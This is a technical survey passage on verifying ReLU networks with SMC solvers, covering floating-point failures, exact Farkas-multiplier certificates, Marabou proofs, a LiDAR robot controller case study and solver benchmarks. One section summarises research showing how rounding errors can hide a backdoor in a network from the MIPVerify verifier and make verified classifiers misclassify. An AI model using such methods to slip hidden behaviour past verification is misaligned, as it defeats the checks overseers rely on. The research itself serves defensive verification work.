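Suppose x2 in the three-neuron example must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the query is y ≥ 1.5. The query is satisfiable, since (1, 0) gives y = 2, but every counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive. If the convex solver wrongly finds this pattern infeasible, SMC learns the clause "not b1, or not b2, or b3", and the SAT solver never tries the pattern again. SMC then correctly refutes the other seven patterns, runs out of assignments and reports the property as proved.

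Shortening clauses creates more opportunities for error. A deletion filter leaves a neuron out of the clause whenever the solver reports that the remaining constraints are still infeasible. In the same query, the all-active pattern is infeasible because of neuron 3. If the filter tries removing neuron 3 first, and the solver wrongly reports that the other constraints are infeasible, the filter can end with the clause "not b1, or not b2". This clause also rules out the pattern that contains the counterexamples, although the convex solver never tested that pattern. Wrongly reporting that infeasible constraints are feasible does little harm here, because it only makes the clause longer than necessary.

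Branch-and-bound has a similar weakness, since wrongly discarding a case also discards every pattern inside it. But that error affects only one search, while SMC's clauses may be reused in later queries. Sun and colleagues collect the conflicts for each region of a robot's workspace in advance and add them to every later query about that region, so one wrong conflict would affect all of those queries. They prove that their method marks only safe starting positions as safe, but in the version published in 2019 they note that the solver's floating-point arithmetic "may introduce errors that are not analyzed in this paper".

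### Failures of complete verifiers

Two groups have shown that floating-point errors can make MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, give wrong answers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents small networks whose output depends on the order of addition. In double precision, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, because 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1. A mixed-integer solver rearranges sums in ways its user can't easily control, so it can lose a term that the network keeps when it runs. For every network of the simplest design, MIPVerify wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK.

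Zombori and colleagues also used this effect to hide a backdoor from the verifier. A backdoor is behaviour that a particular mark in the input triggers. A very small change to the weights defeats their attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible. The huge weights in these networks also produce huge values of l and u, so the big-M constants may have contributed to the failure. But an SMC formula for the same network would contain the same weights, and the convex solver could lose the same term.

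Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained classifiers without changing their weights. They looked for images that MIPVerify only just accepted as robust, then for a permitted change to each image that made the running network misclassify it. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of convolution, the main operation in image networks. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once with every implementation. The five implementations are mathematically equivalent but round differently, so even a verifier that used exact arithmetic could be wrong about some of them.

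CROWN, a verifier that can prove properties but cannot refute them, did better on these images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the borderline versions, because its looser bounds left a margin for error. When Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they made CROWN falsely prove robustness too. They also reject the simple remedy of verifying a robustness limit of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because such a margin guarantees nothing without a proven bound on the rounding error.

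### Checking a contradiction exactly

A convex solver doesn't have to be reliable if a simpler program checks each contradiction it finds. For linear constraints, Farkas multipliers make this possible:

1. When the LP solver reports that a pattern is infeasible, take the multipliers from it.
2. Round them to nearby fractions.
3. Add up the constraints with these weights in exact arithmetic. Accept the contradiction only if no inequality has a negative multiplier, every variable cancels, and the remaining constant is negative.

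The network's weights cause no difficulty, because every finite floating-point number is exactly equal to some fraction.

Consider the original query y ≥ 2.5 and the pattern in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. The smallest total slack is 0.25, since x1 would have to reach 1.25. An LP solver might return a multiplier of 1.0000000001 for x1 ≤ 1 and values like 0.4999999998 for the other constraints in the conflict. Rounding gives 1 and 1/2:

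| Constraint | Multiplier | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x1 ≥ 0 | 1 | 1 − x1 |
| x1 + x2 − t1 = 0 | 1/2 | x1/2 + x2/2 − t1/2 |
| x1 − x2 − t2 = 0 | 1/2 | x1/2 − x2/2 − t2/2 |
| t1 − h1 = 0 | 1/2 | t1/2 − h1/2 |
| t2 − h2 = 0 | 1/2 | t2/2 − h2/2 |
| −h3 = 0 | 1/2 | −h3/2 |
| h1 + h2 + h3 − y = 0 | 1/2 | h1/2 + h2/2 + h3/2 − y/2 |
| y − 5/2 ≥ 0 | 1/2 | y/2 − 5/4 |

The variables cancel, and the sum is 1 − 5/4 = −1/4. Any solution of the constraints would make every contribution zero or positive, so no solution exists. The calculation uses no tolerance and confirms the clause "not b1, or not b2, or b3".

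For a large network, the right fractions may be hard to guess. The verifier Marabou avoids this problem by giving every variable a lower and an upper bound. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* describes how Marabou's checker computes the largest value that the weighted sum of the equations can take within those bounds. The contradiction is valid if this value is negative, even if some variables don't cancel.

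A checker for SMC could use the same idea without any bounds on the hidden neurons. Each t, h and y has an equation that defines it, so the checker can keep only the solver's multipliers for the inequalities. It then works backwards from the output, choosing each equation's multiplier so that the variable defined by that equation cancels exactly. This leaves only the inputs, which the query already bounds. If the LP solver had returned a multiplier of 1 for x1 ≤ 1 and an inaccurate one of 0.4999 for y ≥ 2.5, the sum would be −0.24975 − 0.0002·x1. Since x1 is at least −1, this is at most −0.24955, and the proof still holds.

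### Proofs of whole queries

A safety proof also has to show that the contradictions cover every case. Marabou searches by splitting on the phases of neurons, and its proof is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each inner node splits on one neuron, and each leaf contains the multipliers for a contradiction. The checker confirms that every split covers both phases and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction.

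Marabou also tightens the bounds on its variables thousands of times during a search, and storing a separate proof for each new bound would take too much memory. It keeps two vectors of multipliers per variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its upper bound, and updates them as the bounds change. Some deductions about ReLUs are not weighted sums of the constraints. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The proof records each of these deductions as a lemma, with the rule that justifies it.

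*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* measured the time needed to record and check proofs on 180 queries about ACAS Xu networks, of which Marabou found 113 unsatisfiable. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking them took less time than solving the queries, by a reported average of 66.5%. The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the check failed at 77 of them, across 16 queries. The solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, then confirmed that all 77 were infeasible, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's answers were right despite the errors in its multipliers. However, ACAS Xu networks are small, and Marabou ran without the features that could not yet produce proofs. Its preprocessing stayed on, but the proofs did not cover it.

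The original checker was an ordinary program that users had to trust. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a more trustworthy replacement written in Imandra, a system in which programmers can also prove theorems about their programs. In *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production is optional and still supports only some of the verifier's features.

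Proof size is a harder problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, so even a small network's proof may need a lot of memory. No method is likely to avoid this for every network, because short proofs for all unsatisfiable queries would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

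*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) does the whole check in exact fractions. One of its two checkers accepts contradictions like the one in the table. The other accepts proofs that some constraints imply a further inequality, which a verifier needs when it fixes a neuron's phase or tightens a bound. In the example, adding x1 ≤ 1 to the equation for t3 gives t3 ≤ −1/2, which proves that neuron 3 is never active.

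Proofs of implied inequalities also help with properties that hold without any margin. For the property y ≤ 2 in the example, the closed query y ≥ 2 is satisfiable, so there is no contradiction to certify. Gokavarapu has the same problem in an example and must strengthen the violation slightly to get a contradiction. Proving the inequality directly avoids this. In the pattern from the table, doubling 1 − x1 ≥ 0 and adding the network's equations gives 2 − y ≥ 0, which is the property. No solver with a positive tolerance could distinguish this case from a slight violation.

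Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables needs at most d + 1 of them, the same limit that Helly's theorem gives for first-layer conflicts. Once an activation pattern is complete, a checker can write every constraint in terms of the inputs, so a network with few inputs needs only a short list of multipliers, even when the clause is long.

### What a certified SMC solver would need

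Much of this also applies to SMC, though its proofs would be lists rather than trees. The proof from the earlier five-check run would consist of five clauses, a set of multipliers for each, and an argument that the clauses contradict each other.

The main change to the algorithm would be adding a clause only after its contradiction passes the exact check. SMC's check on the sum of slacks already produces the multipliers. If the exact check fails, the solver can send that one pattern to an exact solver, as the Marabou experiments did with cvc5, and either obtain a valid contradiction or find a counterexample in the pattern. Filtering mistakes would no longer matter either, because if the filter removed too many constraints, the remaining ones would be consistent and no multipliers could pass the check.

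In the last step, the SAT solver has to prove that no assignment remains. Many SAT solvers can already log this proof for an independent program to check. The checker would also have to confirm that the solver started only from the original formula and the certified clauses, and that the formula matches the network's stored weights and the property. Clauses from preprocessing or earlier queries would also need their multipliers, so that the checker can confirm that the new query still contains every constraint used to derive them.

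Farkas' lemma applies only to linear constraints, so a curved input set needs an extra step. For a ball of radius ε around x′, the largest value of a·x is a·x′ + ε‖a‖. The norm ‖a‖ may be irrational, but a checker can replace it with a slightly larger fraction and the proof stays valid. Constraints without such a formula would need separate checks.

The Marabou results suggest that recording the multipliers would add little time. They are weaker evidence for an SMC solver built on CPLEX, since Marabou has its own simplex code and updates the multipliers as it runs.

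### Exact mixed-integer solving

The corresponding remedy for a big-M encoding is a mixed-integer solver that uses exact rational arithmetic. Such a solver would keep b at exactly 0 or 1, so a large M could no longer create a false counterexample. A large M would still weaken the relaxation and slow the search, and an M that is too small would still exclude valid inputs.

When Jia and Rinard wrote, exact and conservative mixed-integer solvers existed, but nobody had applied them to neural networks. They saw three obstacles to doing so. First, they expected exact solvers to be too slow for the large calculations in a neural network, though nobody had studied this. Second, the verifier would also have to compute l and u exactly, or at least round them in the safe direction, because a wrong bound makes the encoding wrong. Third, the result would apply only to a network that itself runs in exact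 arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of provided.

For SMC, the first two obstacles are smaller. The convex solver can use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, since only the final sum has to be exact. The basic encoding contains no l or u. Adding the triangle relaxation would bring them back, and each would then need its own proof. Jia and Rinard consider conservative mixed-integer solving more feasible than exact solving. It uses directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that the true value stays between them.

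### The deployed network's own rounding

Exact proofs do not address the third obstacle. Zombori and colleagues argue that verifiers should analyse the network as the computer runs it, including rounding and every possible order of addition. Some incomplete verifiers already widen their bounds to cover rounding errors in the network, but their results hold only for particular implementations. Switching to a faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip can invalidate them. Jia and Rinard therefore ask that verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover.

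If an implementation's output is proven to stay within E of the exact value, SMC can allow for the difference in the query. To show that the deployed output stays below 2.5, it would search for inputs whose exact output y satisfies y ≥ 2.5 − E. Proving a bound E small enough to be useful is difficult because errors can grow from layer to layer.

Jia and Rinard also suggest changing the network so that rounding errors disappear. If every activation is a multiple of s₀, every weight a multiple of s₁, and every bias a multiple of s₀s₁, then each exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. When s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. All implementations and the verifier then agree. But the network also has to round its activations to multiples of s₀, which turns the ReLU into a staircase. Over a bounded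 range, a staircase has finitely many flat steps, so a monotone SMC formula can represent it, though it needs many more Boolean choices than a ReLU, which has only two phases.

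## A worked application: a LiDAR-guided robot with a neural controller

Sun and colleagues used SMC on a complete control loop, in which a network steers a robot and each move changes the network's next input. The robot moves in a flat, convex workspace and must avoid its outer walls and a set of polygonal obstacles. It senses them with a LiDAR scanner, which sends out N laser beams at evenly spaced angles and measures the distance to the first surface each beam hits. A trained ReLU network turns these readings into a control input u, and the robot's state x then changes to

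x′ = Ax + Bu,

where A and B are fixed matrices. The state contains the robot's position and possibly other quantities, such as its velocity. The aim is to compute a set of starting states from which the robot never hits anything, however long it runs.

The model assumes that the scanner has no noise and always faces the same way, as on a quadrotor that holds its yaw angle. Time advances in steps, and a path counts as safe if the robot is clear of obstacles at every step. A fast robot could therefore pass through a thin obstacle between two steps and still count as safe.

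### Regions where the LiDAR image is affine

Suppose a beam points due east, towards a wall 10 metres from the western edge of the workspace. A robot p1 metres from that edge gets a reading of 10 − p1, which is an affine function of its position. Now add a rectangular obstacle whose west side is 6 metres from the edge and runs from 0 to 2 metres north. A robot west of the obstacle gets 6 − p1 if its northward coordinate is between 0 and 2, and 10 − p1 otherwise. The reading jumps by 4 metres when the robot passes the obstacle's corner, so no single affine function covers both cases.

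An SMC formula can only contain affine equations, so it can express either case but not the jump. Extra Boolean variables could choose which surface each beam hits, but a scanner with hundreds of beams would need hundreds of these choices. Sun and colleagues instead cut the workspace into regions in which each beam always hits the same edge. From every corner of the walls and obstacles, they extend a line opposite to each beam until the line meets a surface. In the example, two of these cuts run west from the obstacle's corners.

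Sun and colleagues prove that the LiDAR image is affine within each region. Each beam's direction is fixed and the edge it hits is straight, so the point of contact is an affine function of the robot's position. If the scanner turned as the robot moved, the direction would vary within a region and the proof would fail.

With 8 beams and 8 corners, the workspace splits into 111 regions, computed in 0.015 seconds. With 298 beams and 12 corners, it splits into 142,487 regions, computed in 87 seconds. Real scanners can provide about 270 angles. In these measurements, the number of regions grows roughly quadratically with the number of beams, not exponentially as Sun and colleagues write. Going from 120 beams to 298 multiplies the number of regions by 6.1, close to the (298/120)² ≈ 6.2 that quadratic growth predicts. The number cannot grow faster than this, because each beam adds at most one straight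 cut per corner and two straight cuts cross at most once. The exponential growth comes from the other components of the state, such as velocity, which the method divides into small cubes.

### One query per transition

A cell combines one region of the workspace with one cube for the rest of the state. The algorithm starts by assuming that the robot can go from any cell to any other in one step, and then tries to rule transitions out. For a transition from cell s to cell s′, the SMC query asks for values that satisfy all of these constraints:

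- x lies in s and x′ lies in s′
- the LiDAR image is the affine function of position that belongs to s
- the network, encoded with the usual clauses for each ReLU, turns this image into u
- x′ = Ax + Bu

If the query is unsatisfiable, the algorithm deletes the transition. The solver's tolerance δ is harmless here, because a false "satisfiable" result only keeps a transition that the robot cannot make.

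The algorithm then marks a cell as unsafe if it contains any part of a wall or obstacle. It also marks every cell with a transition into an unsafe cell, and repeats this step until it finds no more cells to mark. The remaining cells are safe.

A workspace with 142,487 regions has about 20 billion ordered pairs of regions, too many to test individually. Sun and colleagues therefore build a second, coarser partition using only a few of the beams. They first check whether the robot can go from s to any point in a coarse region. If it cannot, they delete the transitions from s to all the smaller regions inside it. Only the destination can be coarse, because the LiDAR image must be an affine function of the robot's position throughout the starting region.

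Sun and colleagues prove that every state in the resulting set is safe, but the set may leave out other safe states. Suppose the robot can move from cell A only to the northern part of cell B, and can hit an obstacle only from the southern part of B. No path from A leads to a collision, but the algorithm still marks A as unsafe. *NNV* (2020), which presents another verifier for neural control systems, calls the SMC approach very promising for discrete linear systems because it is sound and complete, but the completeness applies to each transition query, not to the set of safe states.

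The proof also assumes that every step ends inside the state space. A step that carries the robot past an outer wall ends in no cell, so the algorithm as written has no transition for it. An extra query could cover this case, since the area outside a convex polygon is a union of half-planes and can be written as one clause.

### Learning a region's clauses in advance

The robot's region limits the possible LiDAR images, which limit the possible activation patterns. These limits don't depend on where the robot goes next, so Sun and colleagues compute them once for each region, before testing any transitions. They drop the dynamics and the destination from the query and keep the starting region, the affine map and the network. They run the SMC solver repeatedly on this reduced problem, storing every conflict clause it learns, until no patterns remain.

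To search for other patterns after finding a feasible one, the solver has to add a clause that temporarily blocks it. The solver must remove these blocking clauses afterward, because the robot can produce the patterns they exclude. It can keep the conflict clauses, because later queries from the same region only add constraints, as in the refinements that Elsaleh and colleagues describe.

With the stored clauses, the SAT solver can propose only feasible patterns, so a later query needs at most one feasibility check for each of them. Sun and colleagues measured the pre-processing for 29 networks in one region, using SatEX on a laptop-class processor. These are some of the results:

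| Hidden layers | Neurons | Feasible patterns | Conflict clauses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 11 | 60 | 2.8 s |
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 364 | 43 s |
| 1 | 702 | 1,722 | 6,521 | 8,813 s |
| 2 | 62 | 35 | 1,692 | 53 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 5,629 | 293 s |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 44,773 | 12,533 s |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 319 | 5.7 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 72,051 | 12,620 s |
| 4 | 42 | 5 | 1,328 | 90 s |

Sun and colleagues compare the 11 feasible patterns of the smallest network here with 2³², or 4.3 billion, possible ones. Their neuron counts seem to include two output neurons without ReLUs, since the paper describes the 82-neuron network as two layers of 40. If so, the smallest network has 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible patterns, and 11 is still a tiny fraction of them.

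Few patterns are feasible because, within a region, the whole LiDAR image depends on just two position coordinates, so each first-layer neuron switches phase along a straight line across the floor. Thirty lines can cut a plane into at most 466 pieces, and many of the lines will miss a small region. If ten lines cross the region without meeting inside it, they cut it into exactly 11 pieces.

The first layer's conflict clauses are short for the same reason. By Helly's theorem, a minimal conflict in two dimensions involves at most three inequalities, so each clause has at most three literals and rules out at least an eighth of all patterns. This holds even if the scanner has hundreds of beams.

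Depth makes the search much harder. At 102 neurons, the network with two hidden layers needs 15 times as many clauses as the one with a single hidden layer and takes 7 times as long, although it has fewer feasible patterns. At 62 neurons, going from two hidden layers to three multiplies the number of clauses by 43 and the time by 237, probably because conflicts in later layers produce longer clauses.

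But the three-layer result reflects the search method more than the difficulty of the problem. The network's 60 ReLUs divide the region into only 45 pieces, and SMC took three and a half hours to find them. A simpler program could start with the region as a polygon and go through the neurons layer by layer, splitting each piece that a neuron's switching line crosses. The number of pieces would never exceed 45, so the program would need at most 45 × 60 = 2,700 tests of a line against a polygon, which would take well under a second. In more than two dimensions, each test becomes a pair of LPs and the number of pieces can grow quickly, but the program still avoids checking most of the infeasible patterns.

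The number of feasible patterns also depends on the starting region. For the network with two layers of 40 neurons, Sun and colleagues tried eight regions and found between 3 and 55 feasible patterns in each, taking 54 to 216 seconds per region. Larger regions generally had more patterns.

### What the stored clauses save

Sun and colleagues then timed transition checks for 17 networks, with and without the stored clauses, and stopped each check after an hour. Their results include these:

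| Hidden layers | Neurons | With stored clauses | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 0.51 s | 50.1 s |
| 1 | 132 | 20.4 s | over 1 hour |
| 2 | 22 | 0.11 s | 15.9 s |
| 2 | 102 | 11.1 s | over 1 hour |
| 2 | 142 | 0.76 s | over 1 hour |
| 2 | 182 | 193.7 s | over 1 hour |
| 3 | 32 | 0.39 s | 388.5 s |
| 3 | 62 | 59.4 s | over 1 hour |

Only three of the 17 checks finished without the clauses, and adding the clauses made those three about 100, 150 and 1,000 times faster. With the clauses, 13 of the other 14 checks took less than a minute.

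These times exclude pre-processing, but the checks soon save more time than it takes. For the three-layer network with 62 neurons, pre-processing takes 12,620 seconds and each check saves at least 3,540 seconds, so four checks are enough to recover the time. For the single-layer network with 82 neurons, one check is enough. Sun and colleagues do not give this network's pre-processing time, but networks with 72 and 92 neurons took 11 and 18 seconds, and the clauses save nearly 50 seconds per check.

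Finding every feasible pattern can take less time than answering one question about them, probably because a full query can fail in more ways. If a pattern contradicts both the starting region and the destination, the solver may use the conflict with the destination, which involves many neurons and gives a long clause. The same thing happened in the three-neuron example when the deletion filter ended with the nine-constraint set. The reduced problem has no destination, so the solver can learn only from conflicts within the region.

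The experiments support reusing clauses but provide little evidence of SMC's advantage over other methods. Sun and colleagues compare SMC only with itself on these queries. To compare it with mixed-integer solvers, they rely on experiments by Shoukry and colleagues on other problems. A mixed-integer solver could use the stored clauses too, since "not b1, or b2" is the same as the inequality b2 ≥ b1 for 0/1 variables.

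The networks are also small. The three-layer network that took three and a half hours to pre-process has a fifth as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network and half as many layers. Sun and colleagues report one time for each transition check but don't say whether the transition was possible. The times vary irregularly with network size.

They also time each stage separately and do not report a complete run that ends with a set of safe states. The pre-processing alone could be a large part of such a run. For the 82-neuron network, it averaged 124 seconds per region over the eight regions. At that rate, 111 regions would take about four hours and 142,487 regions more than 200 days on one machine. The regions in the finer partition are smaller, though, and would probably take less time each.

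### Random noise

If random noise can push the robot anywhere, every transition is possible and the original algorithm marks every cell as unsafe. *Formal Verification of Stochastic ReLU Neural Network Control System*, Shiqi Sun's 2020 dissertation at Duke University, replaces the yes/no transitions with upper bounds on their probabilities. (Xiaowu Sun, of the original study, is a different person.) The noise is Gaussian, and the goal is to bound the probability that the robot is in an unsafe position after k steps.

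The SMC query accounts for the noise indirectly, by checking whether the average next state, AX + Bu, can be close enough to the destination for the robot to land there with probability q or more. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the destination runs from 0 to 4 metres along a line. A robot whose average next position is −1 has about a 16% chance of landing above 0. For q = 0.16, the average can therefore be anywhere from −1 to 5. In general, each face of the destination cell shifts by an amount that depends on q, so the enlarged or shrunken cell stays convex and can be used in an SMC formula. If the query is unsatisfiable, the transition has a probability below q from every point in the starting cell.

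The dissertation raises q in small steps until the query becomes unsatisfiable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, use binary search instead, which finds q to within 0.01 in seven queries rather than up to 100. The clauses from pre-processing a region would be valid in every query, because only the condition on the destination changes.

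To cover several steps, the probability of ending up in an unsafe position k + 1 steps after leaving a cell is bounded by a sum over all possible next cells. Each term is the bound on the transition to that next cell times the cell's own bound for k steps. This sum can be very loose. If the robot reaches cell A with probability 0.9 from the left of its current cell, and cell B with probability 0.9 from the right, the two transition bounds add up to 1.8, although no starting point reaches both with high probability.

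Sun, Zhang and colleagues correct for this in two ways. If no average next state gives a probability of at least p for both A and B, they merge the two into one destination, whose bound is the larger of the two bounds plus p. With p = 0.05, this gives 0.95 instead of 1.8. They also count the most dangerous destinations first and stop when the total probability reaches 1. They tighten the bounds further by splitting large cells, using the worst-case points that the solver returns to decide where to cut.

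The test robot's network had 32 neurons in three hidden layers. For 3, 6 and 9 steps, the method's bounds on the probability of a violation were tighter than those of an earlier method by Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta. For one cell, the probability estimated from about 10,000 simulated paths was always below the computed bound, though the gap widened with the number of steps. The paper gives no running times, so it is unknown how long it takes to answer several SMC queries for each pair of cells.

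### Robustness contracts

*Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) applies a similar method to image classifiers and learned controllers. A robustness contract states that if a network's input stays close to a reference input, its output stays close to the reference output. Each contract can define closeness differently, so the same framework covers several notions of robustness. The verifier searches for an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second.

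Nuzzo (2021), in *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, describes the algorithm as SMC combined with infeasibility certificates from Lagrangian duality, which extend Farkas multipliers to nonlinear convex constraints. Nuzzo also proposes using contracts to verify a control loop in parts. One contract limits the errors of the network that interprets the sensor data, and a separate check shows that the controller can tolerate errors of that size. This could avoid searching over the phases of both networks at once. The robot study didn't need such a search because its LiDAR image was an exact affine function of position.

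## How SMC and mixed-integer solvers compare when there are many Boolean variables

Sun and colleagues chose SMC over a MILP for the robot partly because it had done better in earlier experiments on problems with relatively many Boolean variables. Shoukry and colleagues ran those experiments, comparing SatEX with CPLEX and Z3 on synthetic formulas, the problem of sensors under attack, and route planning for robots. None of these problems contains a neural network. A ReLU query also differs from most of them in that it has many Boolean variables, but a solver can deduce almost nothing from them alone.

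### The synthetic formulas

Shoukry and colleagues built formulas with 1,000 to 130,000 Boolean clauses from the 2014 SAT competition, using at most 4,288 Boolean variables. They then added clauses of the form "not bᵢ, or hᵢ(x) ≤ 0", where bᵢ is one of the existing Boolean variables and hᵢ is a random affine function of 100 real variables. The computer had a 2.5 GHz Intel Core i7 processor and 16 GB of memory, and CPLEX could use up to four cores.

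CPLEX was faster on formulas with fewer than about 15,000 Boolean clauses. SatEX was faster on larger ones, and on the largest it was 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. As the formulas grew, SatEX also eventually became more than ten times faster than Z3. Since SatEX uses Z3 as its SAT solver, the difference between them must lie in how they handle the real variables.

Another test fixed the number of Boolean clauses at 7,000 and raised the number of real variables from 500 to 13,000. Z3 timed out at 600 seconds once there were more than 1,500 real variables. SatEX was about twice as fast as CPLEX at first, and the gap narrowed as the number of real variables grew. Shoukry and colleagues expected this, since MILP solvers do well when constraints on real numbers dominate. SatEX's early lead is odd, though, because CPLEX was faster in the first test at 7,000 clauses with only 100 real variables,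 and adding real variables should have helped it further. The threshold of 15,000 clauses therefore probably depends on the particular formulas.

The nine unsatisfiable formulas were much smaller, with 225 to 960 Boolean clauses and 500 real variables. On these, SatEX was about 100 times as fast as CPLEX and about as fast as Z3.

### What these tests measure

Shoukry and colleagues generated the affine constraints in the satisfiable formulas so that SatEX would stop after one pass through its loop. SatEX therefore never has to learn a conflict clause on these formulas, and the choice between slack-based and IIS-based clauses makes no difference.

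In the unsatisfiable formulas, the Boolean clauses contradict each other even without the real variables, so the SAT solver can refute them without solving any convex programs. This explains the near tie with Z3, because SatEX then does little more than run Z3's Boolean engine.

Both tests effectively compare a SAT solver with a MILP solver on a SAT problem. The result is real, because MILP solvers handle pure logic poorly. But the formulas were designed so that the convex solver could not reject one assignment after another, which is the main risk in SMC. The tests also show that the number of Boolean clauses is a poor predictor of difficulty, since SatEX won easily on a few hundred hard clauses and lost on several thousand easier ones.

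### Problems where the convex constraints matter

The sensor problem is a better test of the whole loop because the only purely Boolean condition in its formula is the limit on the number of attacks. SatEX was up to ten times as fast as CPLEX, and its lead grew as sensors were added. Z3 exceeded 600 seconds every time, possibly because the constraints are quadratic. The size of these problems is unclear, however, because the 2018 paper plots results for 40 to 200 sensors, while Shoukry and colleagues plot 500 to 4,000 in the 2017 version and report the same advantage.

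This benchmark looks most like a ReLU query, with many indicators and hardly any Boolean clauses, so it is the best evidence that SMC's advantage might carry over to ReLU networks. But it resembles a network with only one layer. Every sensor's constraint applies directly to the state x, so Helly's theorem keeps the conflicts short, as it does in a network's first layer. The problem has no deeper layers, where the clauses would grow.

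Route planning involves much more Boolean logic. Shoukry and colleagues modelled a quadrotor with 14 state variables in a space 4 metres wide, 4 metres high and 6 to 15 metres long, divided into one-metre cubes with some random obstacles. A longer space requires more time steps and therefore more Boolean variables. SatEX with prefix-based clauses was faster than CPLEX running on one core, and its lead grew with the length of the space. Z3 and dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, both ran for more than 15 minutes. The prefix-based clauses rely on the chain of forced choices that ReLU indicators lack.

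They also timed SatEX, without a MILP solver for comparison, on teams of robots that must avoid each other. In the simple task each robot only has to reach a target. In the complex one, all the robots must repeatedly meet in one region, and groups of them must repeatedly visit two others. These are the times for robots with four state variables each:

| Robots | Boolean variables (simple task) | Time | Boolean variables (complex task) | Time |
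|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 0.33 s | 2,370 | 19 s |
| 4 | 180 | 0.96 s | 4,648 | 444 s |
| 6 | 342 | 26 s | 7,406 | over 30 min |
| 8 | 552 | 1,230 s | 10,644 | over 30 min |

Going from four robots to eight in the simple task triples the number of Boolean variables and multiplies the time by almost 1,300. The eight-robot problem, with 552 Boolean variables, takes nearly three times as long as a four-robot problem with 4,648. The extra time presumably comes from avoiding collisions, which the number of Boolean variables doesn't capture. Every pair of robots needs its own separation constraints, and SatEX detects an impossible combination of these constraints only when a convex program fails.

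### An independent comparison on bin packing

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Process Systems Engineering* (Mistry, Callia D'Iddio and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of solver on 500 bin-packing problems, in which rectangles must fit into as few bins as possible. If two rectangles share a bin, one must be left of, right of, above or below the other, so the problem combines either/or choices with linear inequalities, much as SMC formulas do. Each solver had one thread and one hour per problem.

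CPLEX solved 137 of the problems and Gurobi 130. A simple method that called Z3 repeatedly, allowing one bin fewer each time, solved 120. A more elaborate method solved 273, about twice as many as either MILP solver. After each failure, it used Z3 to find a contradictory subset of the constraints, then used the rectangles in that subset to decide where to branch. It also relied on bins being interchangeable, so some of the gain is specific to packing.

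Using a SAT solver for the logic brought no advantage by itself. The gain came with a better use of conflicts, and it depended on the conflicts being small. In the three problem classes with many small rectangles, the contradictory subsets were large and slow to find, and the elaborate method solved 36 of 150 problems, compared with 32 for CPLEX and 34 for Gurobi.

### Does the advantage carry over to ReLU networks?

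The formula for an ACAS Xu network has 1,200 neuron clauses, but none is purely Boolean. In the synthetic test, the MILP solver CPLEX was faster than the SMC solver even with 1,000 Boolean clauses. If these results apply to ReLU networks, they favour the MILP solver.

The best argument for SMC is that pre-processing can add many Boolean constraints for the SAT solver to handle. For the robot's three-layer network with 60 ReLUs, it produced 72,051 conflict clauses, far more than the 15,000 at which SatEX overtook CPLEX. But a verifier that stored the network's 45 feasible patterns instead of the clauses could answer each later query by solving at most 45 small LPs, without a SAT solver. This would probably take much less than the 59 seconds that SMC needed.

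Elsaleh and colleagues measured how often stored clauses help a verifier that already discards cases by other means. For each digit image, they used a series of queries to search for the largest safe change. The verifier recorded an average of 107 conflicts per search, which let it discard a case or fix a phase only 8.2 times. With reuse, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In a spacecraft-docking problem, where the program repeatedly halved the set of inputs, 7.9 conflicts per task led to 1.7 discarded cases or fixed phases, and the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. On traffic signs, 930 of 1,000 images produced no conflicts to reuse.

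These gains are below a factor of two, while stored clauses made the robot's transition checks at least 100 times faster wherever both versions finished. The difference is probably due to the baselines. Marabou, which Elsaleh and colleagues extended, computes bounds at every step and so avoids many bad patterns without learned clauses. Basic SMC doesn't, so learned clauses can speed it up more. Elsaleh and colleagues' clauses may also have been longer than necessary, since the basic version of their method lists every phase that the search had fixed when it failed.

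SMC would benefit more directly from a property with many logical constraints. The digit classifier's nine alternatives fit in one clause, which is too little to matter. But a neural controller with a mission like the complex robot task would add thousands of Boolean variables and clauses that relate them. The SAT solver could then reject a plan that breaks the mission's rules without checking the network's constraints. Prefix-based clauses could also help rule out impossible routes.

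The network itself gets harder to analyze in such a problem because the formula needs a copy of it for each step. Following a controller with 300 ReLUs for ten steps takes ten copies and 3,000 indicators. Each copy's input depends on the previous copy's output, so the ten copies behave like a single network with ten times as many layers. A conflict in the last step can involve phases from all the earlier ones, which gives long clauses. Sun and colleagues avoided this by checking one step at a time, but this marked some safe states as unsafe.

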